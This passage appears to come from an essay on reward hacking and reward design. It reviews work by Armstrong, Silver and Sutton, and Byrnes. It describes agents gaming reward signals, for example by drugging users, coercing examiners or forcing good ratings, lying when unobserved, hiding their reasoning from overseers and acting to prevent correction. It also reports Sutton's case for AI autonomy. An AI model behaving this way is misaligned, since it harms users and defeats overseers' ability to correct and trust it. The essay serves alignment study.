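| They will agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

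In the second case, the standard agent knows what answer it would get and avoids hearing it. While undecided, it values the money at half of 10, more than it could earn as a doctor. A household robot that learned its owner's priorities by asking might likewise avoid a question whose answer would mean more work.

The counterfactual method works because the agent can't change what would have happened under a plan it didn't follow. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the envelope would have contained. To use the method outside a grid, a designer would have to define exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

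These results conflict with the advice to keep correcting a reward model. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Amodei and colleagues describe the opposite approach, training the reward model first and then freezing it, but that leaves the agent free to exploit any remaining errors, as in the Atari experiment. The size of the danger depends on the agent. Armstrong and colleagues assume one that understands how its actions affect its future reward and plans accordingly, which the Atari agents didn't need to do.

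### The "Era of Experience" proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver had argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence, but he and Sutton now accept that a single fixed reward doesn't seem enough for an AI that users can steer towards whatever they want.

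One proposal is to have a neural network combine measurements into a reward under the user's guidance. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For someone learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network uses these reports to correct mistakes in how it combines the measurements. The agent can then learn mostly from measurements, which are plentiful, and needs little human feedback, which is scarce.

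This is a structured reward whose weights change, so the user doesn't have to choose them in advance. But Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit any of the measurements:

| Signal | How an agent might raise it |
|---|---|
| Steps taken | Attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker |
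| Hours of sleep | Drug the user |
| Spanish exam results | Bribe or threaten the examiner |
| User's satisfaction | Force the user to give good ratings |

Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver argues that feedback would change an agent's goal before the agent did much harm. An AI told to make paperclips would notice people's distress when it made too many, and would switch to a different combination of signals. Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. His argument is plausible if the agent can't control the people giving feedback, but Byrnes is concerned with an agent that can, which could manipulate the satisfaction score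 like any other measurement.

One reply to Byrnes is that an agent would form its goals early in training, while it was still too weak to force anyone to do anything. Its attempts at manipulation would then earn bad ratings, and it might learn to dislike them. That could work, but only if the agent still dislikes manipulation once it is strong enough to succeed at it. The robot that learned to take clothes to the bathroom instead of the basket shows how a lesson can fail in a new situation.

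Sutton also questions how far people should try to keep control. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. Sutton and Silver have both since founded companies. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton co-founded to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

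### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes has called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it.

His main target is what he calls "behaviourist" rewards, which depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. Suppose an agent gains 5 points from a successful lie and loses 15 if its overseer catches it. With a probability p of being caught, its average gain from lying is

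5 − 20p

If the overseer catches 40 per cent of lies, the agent loses an average of 3 points per lie, so it scores higher by being honest. If it finds a way to lie that is caught only 10 per cent of the time, it gains an average of 3 points per lie. The designer meant to penalise all lying, but the reward penalises only the lies that the overseer catches. Byrnes expects that agents trained on such rewards will eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave unseen.

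Byrnes thinks human brains work differently. A person can feel pleased when they realise that a remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing outside their head has changed. By analogy, part of an agent's reward could depend on its internal activity, such as whether it is planning to deceive someone. Byrnes doesn't know how the human version works and says nobody yet has a reward function that would make a powerful agent of this kind safe.

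Such a reward would also need a reliable way to read an agent's thoughts, and training would give the agent an incentive to disguise them. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Internal activity may be harder to disguise than written reasoning, but the incentive would be the same.

### Is ordinary testing enough?

Developers already deal with faulty rewards by trial and error, changing the reward or the training environment until the agent behaves well. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that this could correct the relatively simple systems of the time without too much harm. Byrnes agrees that the method works today and expects it to keep working for a while.

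A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay makes a bolder case for it, arguing that reward hacking limits what AI can do as well as how safe it is. In the reader's example, a million AI researchers trained on flawed rewards would write papers that look convincing and software that doesn't work, and progress would stall until someone fixed the rewards. On this view, developers will have to solve much of the problem before they can build anything powerful enough to be catastrophic.

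Byrnes replies that developers could get useful work from an agent without solving the problem. They could ask the agent to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only when the money was in the bank and they had checked how it got there. This requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards, which he expects developers to build anyway. He compares the arrangement, which is profitable until the agent can seize the button, to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug.

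The two sides also disagree about whether AI could do the safety research itself. Byrnes thinks that an agent rewarded for convincing people would produce convincing arguments, and that people often accept wrong ones. The reader replies that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it, which is close to the second assumption behind reward modelling. Another comment under the essay suggests that timing matters most. If repairs stop working before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in better methods. If they stop working much later, AI may already have helped find them. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted with safety research.

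Recent results partly support the case for testing and repair. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than most of their rivals. But before Anthropic's models attacked real systems, the company's checks had not revealed how badly they would behave, though it could still investigate and change its training afterwards. Byrnes warns about agents that foresee such corrections and act to prevent them. He adds that early signs of this might not help, because developers would train away the visible behaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

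Amodei and colleagues suggest planting "trip wires", which are weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and stopping the agent if it exploits one. They acknowledge that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere that is harder to notice. Developers can therefore conclude less from an untouched trip wire as agents become more capable.
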